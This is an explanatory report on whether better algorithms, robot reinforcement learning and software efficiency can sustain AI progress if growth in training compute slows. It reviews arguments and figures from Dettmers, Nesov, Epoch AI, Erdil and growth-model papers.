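# Can robot learning and better algorithms sustain AI progress if hardware growth slows?

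## The question and the terms it needs

Over the past decade, artificial intelligence (AI) has improved largely alongside a steep rise in the computation, or compute, that developers use to train their models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks this trend, reports in its overview *AI scaling* that more compute, power and data have consistently improved performance. Compute has grown because chips do more work per dollar and companies spend more on them, but either trend could stall. Epoch AI's *compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* attributes the expected slowdown to uncertain returns, which make investors cautious, and to the longer wait between starting a large project and having a product to sell. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, gave a similar warning in an earlier report and concluded that progress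 would have to come partly from more efficient hardware and algorithms.

Forecasters disagree about what happens then. If compute growth slows, does AI progress slow with it, or can better methods make up the difference?

Pessimists expect AI progress to slow. Dettmers (2025), in *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, expected scaling to last one or two more years, and Nesov (2025), in *Slowdown After 2028*, calculated that growth in training compute would fall from about 3.55-fold a year to 1.4-fold once spending stops rising. Optimists answer that researchers keep getting more out of the same chips, and some add that robots that learn by practice will be able to do work that language models cannot. The answer also matters for policy. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) points out that export controls on advanced chips can slow a country's AI development if new algorithms need more hardware to improve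 results, but will have much less effect if the algorithms work without it.

### Compute, and what software adds to it

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Nesov estimates that GPT-4, which OpenAI trained in 2022, used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Training compute equals the dollars a developer spends multiplied by the hardware's price-performance, or how much computing a dollar buys. A developer with a flat budget can therefore increase training compute only through better chips.

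More compute lowers a model's error in a fairly regular way. A scaling law is a fitted curve that relates the error to training compute, data or model size, and it often takes the form of a power law:

error = a × C⁻ᵇ

where C is compute and a and b are constants that researchers fit to past training runs. With b at 0.05, say, ten times the compute cuts the error by about 11%. The next 11% costs another factor of ten. Steady improvement thus needs compute to keep multiplying, and this is why a slowdown in hardware would hurt.

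Software progress is any reduction in the compute needed to reach a given capability. In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho of Epoch AI (2026) describes it as a leftward shift in the curve of capability plotted against compute. It can come from better algorithms, data or training procedures, so Ho thinks the usual name, "algorithmic progress", is probably a misnomer. The narrower term "algorithmic innovation" covers only new architectures, optimizers and training procedures, not gains from data.

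To put a number on an improvement, researchers use the compute-equivalent gain. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, set out the calculation:

1. Train a model with compute C in the old way and measure its performance.
2. Train with the same C, add the improvement and measure again.
3. Estimate the compute C′ that the old way would need to match the improved score.
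4. Divide: the gain is C′/C.

A method that halves the compute needed for a given score has a gain of 2. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain. A developer who uses 10²⁴ operations with that method gets the score that would have required 2 × 10²⁴ before.

The number applies only to the benchmark used to measure it. Davidson and colleagues estimated the gain for InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI tuned on examples of people following instructions and on human preferences. The gain exceeded 3,900 on instruction following, but there was none on many other language benchmarks. Extra training compute tends to improve performance broadly, so a gain of 5 on one benchmark is usually less useful than five times the compute.

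The gain may also change with the size of the training run. If a method saves half the compute in a small run and nine-tenths in a large one, its gain rises from a factor of 2 to a factor of 10 without any change to the method. This is a scale-dependent improvement. People who compare models from different years will tend to credit the whole factor of 10 to software, although achieving it also required paying for the larger run.

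Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, can also make efficiency gains look larger than they are. Ho gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the capabilities of the language model BERT for about 3% of its training compute. This appears to be a more than thirtyfold gain because the usual count leaves out the compute used to train the larger model, which the smaller one depends on.

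### How a robot learns to insert a plug

Robots are relevant to this question because of a particular way they can learn, which one small task can explain. In *RL Token*, Xu, Springenberg and colleagues (2026) had a robot push an Ethernet connector into a recessed port. The connector catches on the housing if it is slightly crooked or the robot pushes hesitantly, so the task is a good test of precision. A follow-up, *eRLT* (2026), uses USB connectors and the ribbon cables on a computer's motherboard.

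The robot learns a policy, the rule that turns what it senses into what it does next. In this case the policy starts as a vision-language-action model (VLA), which takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. Xu and colleagues used one that produces fifty movements at a time, enough for one second.

Most developers train such models by imitation learning. A person steers the robot by remote control (teleoperation) while the system records the camera images and the arm's movements, and training adjusts the policy to reproduce those movements. The quality of the demonstrations limits how well the policy can perform. If the operators fumble near the socket, the policy learns to fumble there too, and thousands of perfect insertions are hard to record.

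In reinforcement learning (RL) the robot practises instead. It tries the insertion, and a person gives it a reward of 1 for success or 0 for failure. Training shifts the policy towards movements that lead to reward. Because one number has to account for hundreds of small movements, Xu and colleagues trained a second network, called a critic, to estimate how much reward will follow from a given movement in a given situation. A small policy network then adjusts the VLA's proposed movements towards ones the critic scores higher, with a penalty for straying far from the original proposal. A reward also counts for less the later it arrives, so a fast insertion counts for more than a slow one.

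Before practice, the robot often approached the port, backed off, adjusted and tried again. Afterwards, it tended to push the connector in with one motion. When that failed, it kept pressing and wiggled the connector, which no human demonstration had shown. Half of its insertions were faster than the fastest human demonstration. So RL can train a robot to outperform the people who taught it, at least on a short task where success is easy to judge.

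Language models are trained in similar stages. Pretraining, the first and broadest stage, teaches a model to reproduce patterns in large general datasets, mostly of human writing. Reasoning training comes later and is a form of RL in which the model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems, and is rewarded for correct answers.

### Why robots serve as a test

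Language models had an enormous head start in data. *Teach and Grow* (2026) notes that people had already written the text for their own purposes, whereas a record of a robot's movements, contacts and failures does not exist until someone runs a robot or a simulator. In *Closing the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics*, Goldberg (2025) estimated that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the data behind a large vision-language model. The largest robot dataset reported at the time held about one year of data. *A Survey on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) compares tokens, the units into which models divide their data, and finds a gap of the same order. The Open X-Embodiment collection, which pools data from many robots, holds roughly 1/200,000 as many tokens as the text collections for large language models.

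These ratios will go out of date. The VLAs that Xu and colleagues describe already learn from tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations, which is several years' worth at 8,760 hours a year. The shortfall is still at least ten-thousandfold.

The substitutes all have defects. Goldberg finds simulation good enough for flying and walking but unreliable for handling objects, where tiny errors in friction or contact determine whether a grip holds. YouTube has about 35,000 years of video, but flat images do not show exactly how fingers move in space. *Robot Generalization Beyond Volume* (2026) adds that human hands and viewpoints differ from a robot's, which limits how much a robot can learn from video of people at work. Volume alone may not help much either. Goldberg's own company, Ambi Robotics, gathered 22 years of robot data in four years, nearly all of it from sorting packages. A general-purpose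 robot needs transfer, meaning success on objects, places or tasks absent from training, which requires varied data.

Robotics has so little data that progress seems to depend on learning more from each hour of experience. Compute looks like less of a constraint, since the largest models for handling objects typically train with about 1% of the compute of frontier models in other fields, according to Epoch AI's *compute for robotic manipulation*. If better learning methods can substitute for more hardware in any field, robotics is a sensible place to look.

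Success in robot learning would also matter economically, though how much depends on how physical work is defined. Dettmers calls physical tasks the largest economic sector. McKinsey Global Institute's *Agents, robots, and us* gives a smaller share. It estimates that activities needing physical capabilities take up about 35% of US work hours, and more than half the working time of about 40% of the workforce. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Requirements Survey* uses a looser standard, under which only 30.3% of US workers had sedentary jobs in 2025. A shop assistant who stands all day counts as non-sedentary even though little of the job calls for a robot, so McKinsey's 35% is probably the better guide, and it is still a large share of work.

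This test can mislead, however, because robots may often improve mainly through more compute or data, and such improvements don't count against the pessimist. Thompson (2024), in *Neural Scaling Laws in Robotics*, pooled 327 papers and found that robot performance also rises with data, model size and compute along a power law. If robot models use only 1% of the frontier's compute, their developers could scale them up a hundredfold on existing hardware. Robots could then improve for years without new methods, even after frontier compute had stopped growing.

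The plug example shows how hard it is to divide the credit between the RL method and the data that came before it. Xu and colleagues needed between 15 minutes and 5 hours of robot practice, depending on the task, but the practice started from a VLA already trained on a very large set of demonstrations and web data. When they replaced the VLA's features with those of a standard image-recognition network, the robot completed half as many insertions in the same time. The gain over the unpractised VLA comes mostly from the RL method, since the practised robot started from that same VLA. But how fast the robot learned depended a lot on the earlier data.

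### Three claims about software

The claim that software can sustain AI progress may mean that software progress is fast, that it doesn't depend on compute growth, or that it can replace compute growth. People often argue for one of these and conclude another.

The evidence that algorithms are improving quickly is fairly good. Ho estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls several-fold each year, with very wide error bars. But every such estimate comes from years when compute was also growing quickly, so we can't tell from these estimates what would happen if that growth stopped.

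Independence is more doubtful, for two reasons. First, the gain from better algorithms can depend on the scale of training. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* discusses a projection in which better algorithms bring a gain of a factor of 21,400 between 2017 and 2025 with the historical growth in compute, but only 155 if training runs had stayed at 10¹⁸ operations. Second, researchers need compute to test their ideas. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* presents the sceptic's argument that later discoveries take more experiments than early ones, so discoveries should slow if the stock of chips is fixed. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) build a model with this kind of dependence. They measure progress by the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured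 by how long it takes a skilled human, that an AI system completes half the time. In the model, halving compute growth also halves growth in the time horizon. They acknowledge that one of the assumptions behind this result is contestable.

Replacement requires more than either. If, for illustration, software progress triples efficiency every year, multiplying that rate by each of Nesov's two figures for growth in training compute gives the two corresponding rates of growth in effective compute.

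| Case | Compute growth per year | Efficiency growth per year | Time for effective compute to grow 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the slowdown | 3.55× | 3× | 1.9 years |
| Compute slows, software keeps its pace | 1.4× | 3× | 3.2 years |
| Compute slows, software slows in proportion | 1.4× | 1.3× | 7.3 years |
| Compute slows, software makes up the difference | 1.4× | 7.6× | 1.9 years |

A hardware slowdown therefore stretches two years of progress into a little over three, even if software progress is fast and doesn't depend on compute at all. To cancel the slowdown, software progress would have to multiply efficiency by 7.6 each year instead of 3. If software depends on compute as strongly as in the third case, the same progress takes more than seven years, and the pessimists are largely right.

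Some kinds of software progress could not replace compute, however fast they happened. Distillation, for example, lets developers match an existing model with little compute, which can appear as a very large gain on the usual measure of software progress. But Ho notes that it does not let a developer whose largest training run used 10²⁵ operations reach higher capabilities with another run of that size.

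## Arguments that progress will slow when hardware and spending do

Pessimists agree that compute growth will slow, but for different reasons. Some expect chips to stop improving. Others expect better chips but think that buyers will run out of money for ever larger systems, or that data centres will take longer and longer to build. These reasons all concern hardware, so pessimists also need a claim about software to conclude that AI progress will slow.

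### Dettmers on the physical limits of chips

The argument about chips comes from Dettmers, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI who developed widely used methods for running models with less precise numbers. His December 2025 essay starts from the fact that a chip can calculate only with numbers that have reached its arithmetic units. He argues that the resources needed to move them there grow with the square of the distance. Processor caches, the small memories that hold data a processor will soon need, are an example. All three levels use the same technology, but the larger ones are slower because their data sit further from the core.

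Smaller transistors greatly reduce the space needed for arithmetic but reduce the space needed for memory less, so memory now takes up almost all of a chip's area. Dettmers thinks a manufacturer could easily build a chip that performs 10¹⁹ operations per second, which is more than Nesov's estimate for the whole cluster that trained GPT-4. But memory could not supply data fast enough, so the extra arithmetic would be useless.

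Dettmers applies the same reasoning to the transformer, the network design behind most language models. A transformer alternates between processing each piece of information locally and pooling information from distant parts of the text, a step called attention. Dettmers considers this close to the most efficient arrangement that physical hardware allows. Research might still improve the pooling step, but with diminishing returns. In the essay, Dettmers does not calculate where the optimum lies or how far today's models are from it.

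Dettmers next argues that, in general, linear progress needs exponential resources. Ideas within a field overlap, so refining an existing idea adds less than an independent idea would. He gives the example of particle physics, where experiments that cost billions have mostly ruled theories out. The scaling laws for AI already follow this pattern. For years this hardly mattered, because chips also improved exponentially and developers could get steady gains for roughly steady increases in spending. Once chips stop improving, the same gains will require exponentially more money.

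Dettmers believes that chips have nearly reached that point. Dettmers argues that performance per dollar peaked around 2018 and that manufacturers have since relied on features they can add only once, such as special units for multiplying matrices, faster memory stacked close to the processor, and arithmetic with 16, then 8, then 4 bits per number. By Nesov's figures, a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips performs about 180 quadrillion operations per second at 16 bits, while Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) gives 720 quadrillion for the same rack at 4 bits. Lower precision therefore quadruples the headline speed, but there is little room to go below 4 bits. Dettmers expects improvements in how racks of chips work together to run out in 2026 or 2027, which is the reason for the estimate of one or two more years of scaling.

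The claim about 2018 is too strong, at least for raw arithmetic. Nesov estimates that performance per chip, at a constant 16-bit precision, rose about eightfold from the A100s in GPT-4's cluster to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which covers more than 500 systems, finds that performance per chip in the leading ones rose 1.6-fold a year between 2019 and 2025. Newer chips cost more, but Nesov's estimates of full system cost imply that a dollar bought twice as much 16-bit arithmetic with GB200 racks as with the previous generation. Dettmers could reply that peak arithmetic is the wrong measure if memory is the bottleneck, so it is important to know how much useful work the chips do.

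### How much useful work is left in the chips

Dan Fu, who leads research on kernels (the low-level programs that run on a chip) at the cloud company Together AI, replied within a week that developers use only a small part of the hardware they already have. According to Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), a summary of Fu's argument, advanced training runs such as those for DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 often perform only about 20% of the operations their chips could. For inference, or running a trained model, the figure is often less than 10%. Fu expects engineers to put much of this unused capacity to work by designing software and hardware together and by training with 4-bit numbers. AI models already help engineers write faster kernels.

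This would multiply training compute by five at most. Nesov's calculations assume 40% utilization, and reaching that from 20% would only double compute. A fivefold gain equals about 15 months of growth at the 3.55-fold annual rate of recent years, or nearly five years at 1.4-fold. Fu's reserve therefore provides more time the slower hardware improves, but developers can use it up only once, like the features on Dettmers's list. Better utilization lets the same chips perform more operations without reducing the number a model needs, so it has the same effect as cheaper hardware, even though programmers achieve it.

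Better programs can recover only part of the unused 80% if chips sit idle because they are waiting for data, as Dettmers's argument implies. Epoch AI found some evidence on this for inference by fitting a model to 111 benchmark runs of Kimi K2.5, an open Chinese language model. Chips reached about 65% of their peak arithmetic speed when arithmetic was the bottleneck, but only 30% of their peak memory speed when memory was. The 30% figure partly reflects time that chips spend communicating with one another, so closing some of the shortfall will require better wiring.

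Fu also argues that released models lag the hardware, because developers trained them on older chips and had not yet fully used the largest new clusters. The figures for 2026 support this. Nesov calculated that the largest systems of 2026 could train a model with about 4 × 10²⁷ operations. The highest estimate that Our World in Data reports from Epoch AI's database is about a quarter of that, 9.4 × 10²⁶, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. However, about half of the notable models in the database have no estimate, including many of the newest. If companies stopped buying chips now, they could probably still train considerably larger models for a while.

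#### Why inference capacity grew faster than compute

Dettmers's case depends on memory, so a measure that includes memory tests it better than peak arithmetic speed does. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li, Epoch AI, November 2026) estimates that the world's capacity for agentic inference, in which a model works through a long task in many steps, grew 4.6-fold in a year. Computing capacity at 8-bit precision grew 2.6-fold over the same period, so each unit of compute supported about 1.8 times as much agentic work as a year before.

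The reason is probably how models generate text. To produce each token, the chips must read the model's weights (its learned numbers) and a stored record of the conversation from memory. Epoch AI gives the example of Kimi K2.6, whose trillion weights take up 500 gigabytes at 4 bits each. A GB200 rack reads 576 terabytes per second, so one pass through the weights takes nearly a thousandth of a second. The rack can serve hundreds of users in the same pass, but it must still read each user's record separately. Memory speed limits this stage, so faster arithmetic alone doesn't help.

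Li's capacity figure uses an index that compares hardware by memory and communication between chips as well as by arithmetic (Li, 2026, *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*). Most of the 1.8-fold difference therefore probably comes from memory and system design. Epoch AI's estimates from May put growth at 4.1-fold a year for memory speed and 3.4-fold for compute, a ratio of 1.2. Dividing 1.8 by 1.2 leaves a factor of about 1.5 for memory capacity, faster links between chips and any software improvements the index captures. This breakdown is only approximate because the two sets of estimates cover different periods.

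Software could easily account for a difference of this size. In speculative decoding, a small model guesses several tokens ahead and the large model checks them in one pass, which reduces memory access. Epoch AI estimates that this raises total output 1.6- to 2-fold. Engineers are still finding improvements, particularly for agents. Long sessions can fill a chip's fast memory, and SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, notes that software must then move stored conversations efficiently to slower memory. According to SemiAnalysis' *AgentX Methodology and Datasets*, the firm's benchmark, built from recorded coding sessions, has prompted more than 50 contributions to the software that serves models. If Li's index rates hardware alone, such improvements add to the 4.6-fold growth.

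These results support Dettmers's view of where the bottleneck is, but they count against the claim that hardware no longer improves meaningfully. They don't refute the forecast, because Dettmers allowed for another year or two of gains from better racks. Faster inference also helps only part of training. It speeds up reasoning training, because the model has to generate many attempts at each problem, but memory speed matters less in pretraining, where the model processes existing text in parallel.

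### Nesov on the end of spending growth

In *Slowdown After 2028*, Nesov assumes that chip price-performance keeps improving at its usual pace and asks what happens when buyers can no longer increase their budgets. He starts from the largest training systems of three years and extends the trend to 2028.

| Year | Chips | 16-bit operations per second | Full cost | Training run it allows (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
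| 2022 | 24,000 A100 | 7.2 × 10¹⁸ | – | 2 × 10²⁵ |
| 2024 | 100,000 H100 | 1 × 10²⁰ | $4–5 billion | 3 × 10²⁶ |
| 2026 | 400,000–500,000 Blackwell | 1.1 × 10²¹ | $22–28 billion | 4 × 10²⁷ |
| 2028 (projected) | – | 1.5 × 10²² | $140 billion | 5 × 10²⁸ |

AI training systems grow about 160-fold between 2022 and 2026, or 3.55-fold a year. Price-performance improves about 1.4-fold a year, and most of the remaining growth comes from budgets, which rise 2.35-fold a year. On this trend, a system for 2030 would cost $770 billion, and Nesov doubts that anyone would pay that unless AI had already become a transformative commercial success. If budgets level off at $140 billion, growth slows to the 1.4-fold a year from price-performance. Training systems will have grown about 2,000-fold between 2022 and 2028, but at 1.4-fold a year the next 2,000-fold increase would take about 22 years.

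Nesov expects the second increase to help less than the first because developers will run out of text. Better algorithms may make this shortage worse. Many recent models use a mixture of experts, a design that activates only part of the network for each token. This design gives better results for the same compute but needs more data. For a model that activates as small a share of its network as DeepSeek-V3, Nesov estimates that the best ratio of data to active parameters is about six times that of an ordinary model. The largest training run of 2028 would then need about 1,400 trillion tokens. Nesov suggests that developers might repeat 100 trillion tokens fourteen times, but doubts that this would work well.

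Commenters on Nesov's post raised two objections to the 22-year figure. One was that Nvidia's profit margins would mostly disappear, cutting the cost of data centres by 30–60%. Nesov replied that even a 60% saving would shorten the 22 years by only about 2.8 years. If the saving came before 2029, it would speed up the present boom and make the later slowdown look sharper.

Another commenter preferred to count chips rather than dollars. Chip factories may keep expanding after AI companies stop taking a larger share of their output, and the commenter guessed that production would grow 1.3-fold a year and chip performance 1.2-fold. Together these give 1.56-fold annual growth, so a 2,000-fold increase would take about 17 years. But if budgets are flat, buyers can take the extra output only if chips become cheaper, and Nesov pointed out that silicon wafers are becoming more complicated to make.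 The commenter conceded that the production figure might be too high after 2035. There would still be a slowdown if either objection were right.

The result is much more sensitive to price-performance. If that improved 1.2-fold a year instead of 1.4-fold, the second 2,000-fold increase would take about 42 years. One large data centre suggests that improvements in chips don't always reach the buyer as lower costs. Epoch AI puts the cost of the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle, the largest known in mid-2026, at $35 billion for the equivalent of 700,000 H100 chips. That is $50,000 per H100-equivalent, compared with Nesov's $45,000 for 2024 systems and about $22,000 for 2026 systems. However, this is only one site, and the total may include buildings and power equipment that will outlast the chips.

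Spending has not levelled off. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure between July and September 2026. Its compute spending is growing 4-fold a year, compared with 3-fold at OpenAI. Growth is slower across the industry. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), capital spending by the largest cloud companies had quadrupled since GPT-4's release in March 2023, which works out at about 1.6-fold a year.

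Chip sales are also growing quickly, though more slowly than at the start of the boom. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly 6-fold in 2023. There are hints of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin. So the condition for Nesov's slowdown has not yet been met, as Nesov expected for 2026.

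### Longer waits for data centres

Epoch AI expects a more gradual slowdown that could begin before investors reach the limit of what they can pay. Nobody knows how profitable a system a thousand times larger would be, so investors prefer to fund one expansion, see how the resulting products sell and then decide on the next. Each expansion takes longer than the last because larger projects need things that don't exist yet.

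Larger investments in compute take longer to complete, and Epoch AI estimates that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year. A company can rent up to $30 million of chips almost immediately, but buying up to $1 billion's worth takes about half a year. An investment of around $3 billion usually requires a new data centre, which takes one to two years. At $10–30 billion it may also require a power plant, and the wait is two to three years. An investment of $300 billion would require new chip factories, which take four to five years. OpenAI's compute spending was growing 2.2-fold a year when Epoch AI made its estimate. At that rate a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2030, but the longer waits push it back to about 2035.

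The size of this delay is uncertain. The company xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days, when one or two years was typical, and developers can apply for permits before they have funding. Epoch AI acknowledges that lead times might grow only half as fast as it estimates. Training runs could also avoid the slowdown for a year or two if laboratories devote a larger share of their compute to them.

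The waits had not visibly slowed the leading laboratories by late 2026, since OpenAI's compute spending was growing faster than the 2.2-fold in the forecast. But the laboratories are growing partly by taking a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI separately estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about 4-fold a year in 2024 and 2025, while the global stock tripled in 2025. A laboratory's share cannot rise indefinitely, and once it stops rising, the laboratory's compute can grow only as fast as the world's supply.

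Investors also have less reason to hesitate than they did in 2025. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that demand for tokens was growing about 10-fold a year and the capacity to produce them 3.4-fold, although the evidence on demand is rough. In November, Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) still described demand for chips as exceeding supply. Strong demand makes new data centres easier to finance but does little to speed up the construction of chip factories.

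### Erdil on algorithms that need growing compute

These delays would matter much less if algorithms improved at the same pace regardless of compute. Ege Erdil, writing for Epoch AI in 2025, argued that the pace does depend on compute, because researchers need it for the experiments through which they discover new methods. Erdil also thinks that most of the important methods work only in large training runs, which would make them an extreme case of scale-dependent improvement.

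Erdil doubted that AI systems could speed up their own development through software alone. He gave about a 10% chance that, within the next decade, algorithmic progress would run ten times faster for a few months while the stock of compute no more than doubled. He admitted that the arguments against such an acceleration were "not very strong", and put the odds at about even if they failed. But sustaining the current pace of progress requires much less than a tenfold acceleration, so someone could agree with Erdil and still expect that pace to continue.

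Erdil's timeline also depends on the compute needed to run AI systems. Computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, but only about 1,000 times faster at translation and less than ten times faster at the research tasks that AI agents had begun to do. Erdil explains these differences with Moravec's paradox, the observation that the abilities evolution has refined in people are the hardest to reproduce in machines. AI's advantage in speed and cost should therefore shrink as it takes on more human work.

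Erdil concluded that automating all remote work would initially take at least as much computation as the brains of the people who now do it. With spending of $10 trillion a year, the world's data centres could reach about ten times the computing power of all human brains in 20 years, and 20 years was Erdil's median forecast. Erdil is pessimistic about software but fairly optimistic about chips, since this projection assumes that price-performance will keep improving at its present rate for two decades, which Dettmers considers impossible.

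Even if Erdil is right that algorithms depend on compute, progress might take years to slow. The commenter on Nesov's post who expected Nvidia's margins to shrink also guessed, with low confidence, that if AI companies stopped adding compute and staff, the rate of algorithmic progress would halve only after two or three years. In the meantime, companies would learn to use their existing chips and people better. If compute growth slowed sharply by 2029, the commenter expected the effect on AI progress to become obvious around 2031 or 2032.

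### What the arguments assume about software and robots

Nesov's 22-year forecast is for training compute, and it applies to AI progress only if software contributes little. If software tripled efficiency every year regardless of compute, effective compute would grow 2,000-fold in about five years, even after budgets level off. Nesov doesn't argue that software will stall. In the post, Nesov doubts that reasoning training creates new abilities, but in the comments he leaves open when better methods might arrive. The post doesn't discuss robots.

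Epoch AI assumes in its argument about lead times that software progress depends on hardware. Its researchers point out that a laboratory with less compute can run fewer or smaller experiments, but they don't estimate how much this would slow the discovery of new methods. They mention robots only as possible builders of data centres, and call that idea very speculative.

Erdil defends the same assumption in more detail, though with reasoning rather than measurements, and says that researchers understand software efficiency poorly. The forecast covers work that people can do from home, so it excludes robots. Fu supports the opposite view of software with figures on idle chips, which show that engineers could use chips more fully but not that AI researchers will find methods that need fewer operations. Fu's argument doesn't depend on robots either.

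Dettmers makes the strongest claims about software, but his defence of them covers only part of the subject, because developers could still improve a model's training data and procedure even if the transformer were perfect. He also warns that small companies such as Moonshot AI and Z.ai might produce the best model through research, which would turn the large laboratories' hardware into a liability. That could hardly happen if little room remained to improve software.

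Dettmers's own work is a further reason for doubt. In a January 2026 post, he describes raising a small open model's score on SWE-bench, a test of fixing software bugs, from 0% to 24% without a larger model or a better chip. The model often misspelled the names of functions it tried to look up, and much of the gain came from a program that matched its requests to the nearest real name and repaired other formatting errors.

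A later project, SERA, started with 32 GPUs. The team had a larger model generate thousands of examples of work on a particular codebase, then trained a smaller model on them. The smaller model matched the larger one on that codebase and, with enough examples, surpassed it. Because SERA relies on distillation, it provides little evidence about whether software alone can advance the frontier, but it shows that a few researchers can still get a lot from modest hardware.

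Dettmers is also the only one of these writers to make robot learning part of the case for a slowdown. Dettmers's claim that robots follow scaling laws similar to those of language models fits Thompson's pooled results. Dettmers then argues that data from the physical world cost too much to collect, but the essay has no figures for what an hour of robot data costs or how many hours a useful robot would need. It also leaves out the possibility that robots might collect data cheaply while doing paid work.

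The essay's economic argument is less convincing. Dettmers says that specialized machines already run factories efficiently and that the remaining tasks, such as sewing sleeves onto T-shirts or unloading a dishwasher, are worth little. But he also describes physical tasks as the largest sector of the economy. If people still do most of that work, a robot that could learn it would be valuable even if it never replaced a specialized machine.

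## Growth models of software progress, with and without AI researchers

Growth models borrowed from economics use an equation to describe how software progress responds when compute growth slows. They show which quantities matter most, and researchers have begun to measure some of these, but the models can't settle which response to expect.

### Two extreme cases

Suppose Nesov's slowdown cuts growth in training compute from 3.55-fold a year to 1.4-fold, and software progress starts at 3-fold a year. Because compute and software multiply, their doublings add. Compute growth falls from 1.83 doublings a year to 0.49, and software progress starts at 1.58.

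Even if software progress doesn't depend on compute, growth in effective compute slows from about 10.7-fold a year to 4.2-fold. That is 2.07 doublings a year instead of 3.41, or 61% of the old pace. To restore the old pace, software would have to improve 7.6-fold a year instead of 3-fold, which means doubling 1.85 times as often.

At the other extreme, software progress slows in proportion to compute growth. Compute doubles only 27% as often, so software does too, improving only about 1.34-fold a year. Effective compute then grows about 1.9-fold a year.

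Growing 10.7-fold a year for five years would multiply effective compute by about 140,000. With slower compute growth, the five-year factor would be 1,300 if software progress is independent of compute, 170 if half of it depends on compute, and 23 if all of it does.

### A model in which software follows compute

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* takes the pessimistic extreme and derives it from two equations:

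time horizon = F(A × C)

yearly improvement in A ∝ A¹⁻ᵝ × Eᵏ

Here A is software efficiency, C is training compute and E is the compute that researchers use for experiments. The exponent k measures how strongly discovery responds to more experiments, and β measures how much harder improvements become to find as software gets better. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker left out the researchers themselves partly for simplicity, and they acknowledge that this rules out an acceleration driven by software alone.

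If experiments stayed constant, each doubling of A would take longer than the last. Software can improve at a steady rate only if experiments grow fast enough to offset the increasing difficulty. In the long run, each doubling of experiment compute brings k/β doublings of software efficiency, so when compute doubles less often, software efficiency does too.

The model bases F, the function that converts effective compute into a time horizon, on historical trends. Between 2019 and 2025, both the time horizon and compute grew at steady rates. Within the model, that can happen only if F is a power law, meaning that each doubling of effective compute lengthens the time horizon by the same factor. The growth rate of the time horizon is then proportional to the growth rate of compute.

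This result gives only the rate at which software progress eventually settles. The paper estimates that the adjustment takes months while compute grows fast, but it would take longer once compute growth has slowed. With k = 1 and the growth rates above, the number of software doublings per year would take about 16 months to halve. With k = 0.5, it would take about 32 months. A laboratory could therefore see fairly normal software progress for a year or more after compute growth slows.

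#### The test on Llama and Qwen

To test the power law, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker needed models that differed in compute but not in method. They used two families of open models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, each in several sizes. They measured time horizons directly for Llama, though less carefully than usual, and otherwise inferred them from benchmark scores.

Time horizon plotted against compute on logarithmic scales gave roughly straight lines with similar slopes. A single slope explained 91% of the variation within the groups, and 95% after a correction for the balance between training data and model size. That balance varied because, for example, Llama models of every size trained on the same text. The estimated slope of 0.454 means that ten times the compute makes the time horizon about 2.8 times as long.

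The lines flatten somewhat for the largest models, and the paper doesn't treat evidence from two families as decisive. More importantly, the test covers only the first equation, since it measures how one method performs at different scales. The dispute is about whether developers would find fewer new methods with less compute, so an optimist could accept the whole Llama and Qwen result without changing their view.

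The same slope gives an estimate of about 3.5-fold software progress a year. This is close to the 3-fold in the example, but the 95% interval runs from about 2-fold to 37-fold.

#### The projected delays

The paper estimates future compute from OpenAI's 2025 forecasts of its spending, which imply slower growth from about 2028. It projects that AI systems will reach a 50% success rate on month-long tasks in 2033, compared with 2029 if the trend simply continued. The delay for an 80% success rate is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because less of the progress towards them happens before compute growth slows.

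If the flattening in the Llama and Qwen data is real, the delays grow, and a time horizon of one week arrives seven years late instead of the two years in the main version. Adding human researchers to the model makes little difference. If their number keeps growing 1.6-fold a year, halving compute growth cuts growth in the time horizon by 45% instead of 50%.

### What time horizons have done since

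METR, which devised the time horizon measure, has since reported much faster growth. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Time horizons had reached about an hour in March 2025, and by November 2026 public models managed up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks. A doubling time of 3.6 months means tenfold growth a year, compared with about 3.3-fold for the seven-month doubling time in the Whitfill model.

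Because compute and time horizons had previously grown at nearly the same rate, under the model compute for research and training should also have grown about tenfold a year, but it probably grew more slowly. If each dollar buys 1.4 times as much computing as it did the year before, Epoch AI's estimates of spending growth imply that compute grew about 5.6-fold a year at Anthropic and 4.2-fold at OpenAI, and some of that compute went to serving customers. Time horizons have therefore grown faster, relative to compute, than the model predicts.

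One possible reason is a temporary boost from reinforcement learning (RL). *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis from early 2026, already estimated growth at about tenfold a year and forecast that it would slow in 2026 or 2027, once RL took up a sizable share of compute spending. METR's November figure shows no slowdown yet.

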